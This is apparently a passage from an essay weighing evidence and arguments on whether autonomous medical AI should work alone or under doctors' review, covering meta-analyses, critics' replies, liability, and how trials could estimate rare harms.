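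The arithmetic is correct, but how often doctors would overrule such an AI needs to be tested. The meta-analysis covers only particular ways of working, so it does not rule out better arrangements, such as the adaptive help for exercise prescriptions. Evidence from clinics is mixed. The Hindustan Times article, by the physician Rajiva Gupta, cites an analysis of 52 studies. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

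The first claim rests mostly on written or simulated cases. In one comparison, the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which made the AI look better. But newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the studies probably understate what AI can do now. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the result. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

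### The replies

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better diagnoses and better adherence to guidelines may not make patients healthier. He points to a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial is a good reason to measure patients' health directly, but it is not evidence against AI working alone, because clinicians were still making the decisions. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, made a similar complaint about simulated studies. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his prediction concerned the next four years.

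**Unusual cases.** In *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (Blaze Media, 2026), an internist argues that doctors meet "curveballs, and exceptions" every day that no algorithm covers. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge studies in which doctors did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. But o3's lead on complex cases suggests that difficulty alone does not favour doctors. The deciding factor is how well the model does on patients unlike those it learned from.

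**Model failure.** Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. It is much less certain that doctors can also catch a model's everyday errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that patients cannot rely on a doctor's review as a failsafe. It describes a specialist who looks at an ultrasound scan and sees a harmless cyst, which the AI has flagged as probable cancer. Overruling the AI means extra paperwork, and legal liability if the AI turns out to be right, so the specialist has good reason to accept its reading.

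**Responsibility.** Toro-Tobon and colleagues also argue that keeping a doctor in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Removing the doctor does not settle who should bear it. *Beyond the Exam* argues that before deployment we should ask whether an AI can be held accountable like a doctor, which no score can establish. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Emanuel and two other researchers have proposed licensing autonomous medical AI in a similar way to doctors. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unresolved.

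Gupta points out that an accurate diagnosis does not determine whether treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently between a longer life and fewer side effects. A model could ask them about this, and might do it well, but a test that scores every answer against a guideline would count one patient's choice as a mistake.

**Rare harm.** Doctors who check a model can lower its average accuracy and still reduce harm to patients. Suppose that all ten errors made by the 99.9% accurate model are missed emergencies, and that a missed emergency does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary test. Doctors catch eight of the missed emergencies but order 20 unnecessary tests. Total errors rise from ten to 22, but total harm falls from 500 units to 120. The benefit disappears if eight of the 20 mistaken overrides dismiss a real emergency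 rather than order an unnecessary test. Catching eight out of ten is also optimistic, because people are poor at monitoring systems that rarely fail.

### Which parts of the dispute a test can settle

A randomised trial can show whether doctors alone, doctors with AI or AI alone get the best results for a particular task and group of patients. It should measure patients' health as well as diagnoses, and set quotas for unusual cases. Before patients depend on the AI's decisions, a hospital can run it in the background and compare its answers with those doctors give with and without its advice. Switching the AI off at scheduled times shows whether doctors could take over.

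Rare harm is much harder to test. If an AI makes no fatal errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its fatal error rate is about 3/n, so a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a fatal error to conclude that the rate is below one in 10,000. Seeded errors can show how many such mistakes doctors would catch, but not how often the AI would make them. For the rarest harms, the hospital will have to base its decision partly on judgement and continued monitoring.

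Trials cannot settle how many unnecessary medical tests are acceptable to prevent one missed emergency, who should pay when an AI injures someone, or whether a patient has a right to see a human doctor. But their results do limit which answers are reasonable. If doctors catch only one in ten of an AI's dangerous errors under normal working conditions, a hospital cannot fairly hold them responsible for the errors they miss.
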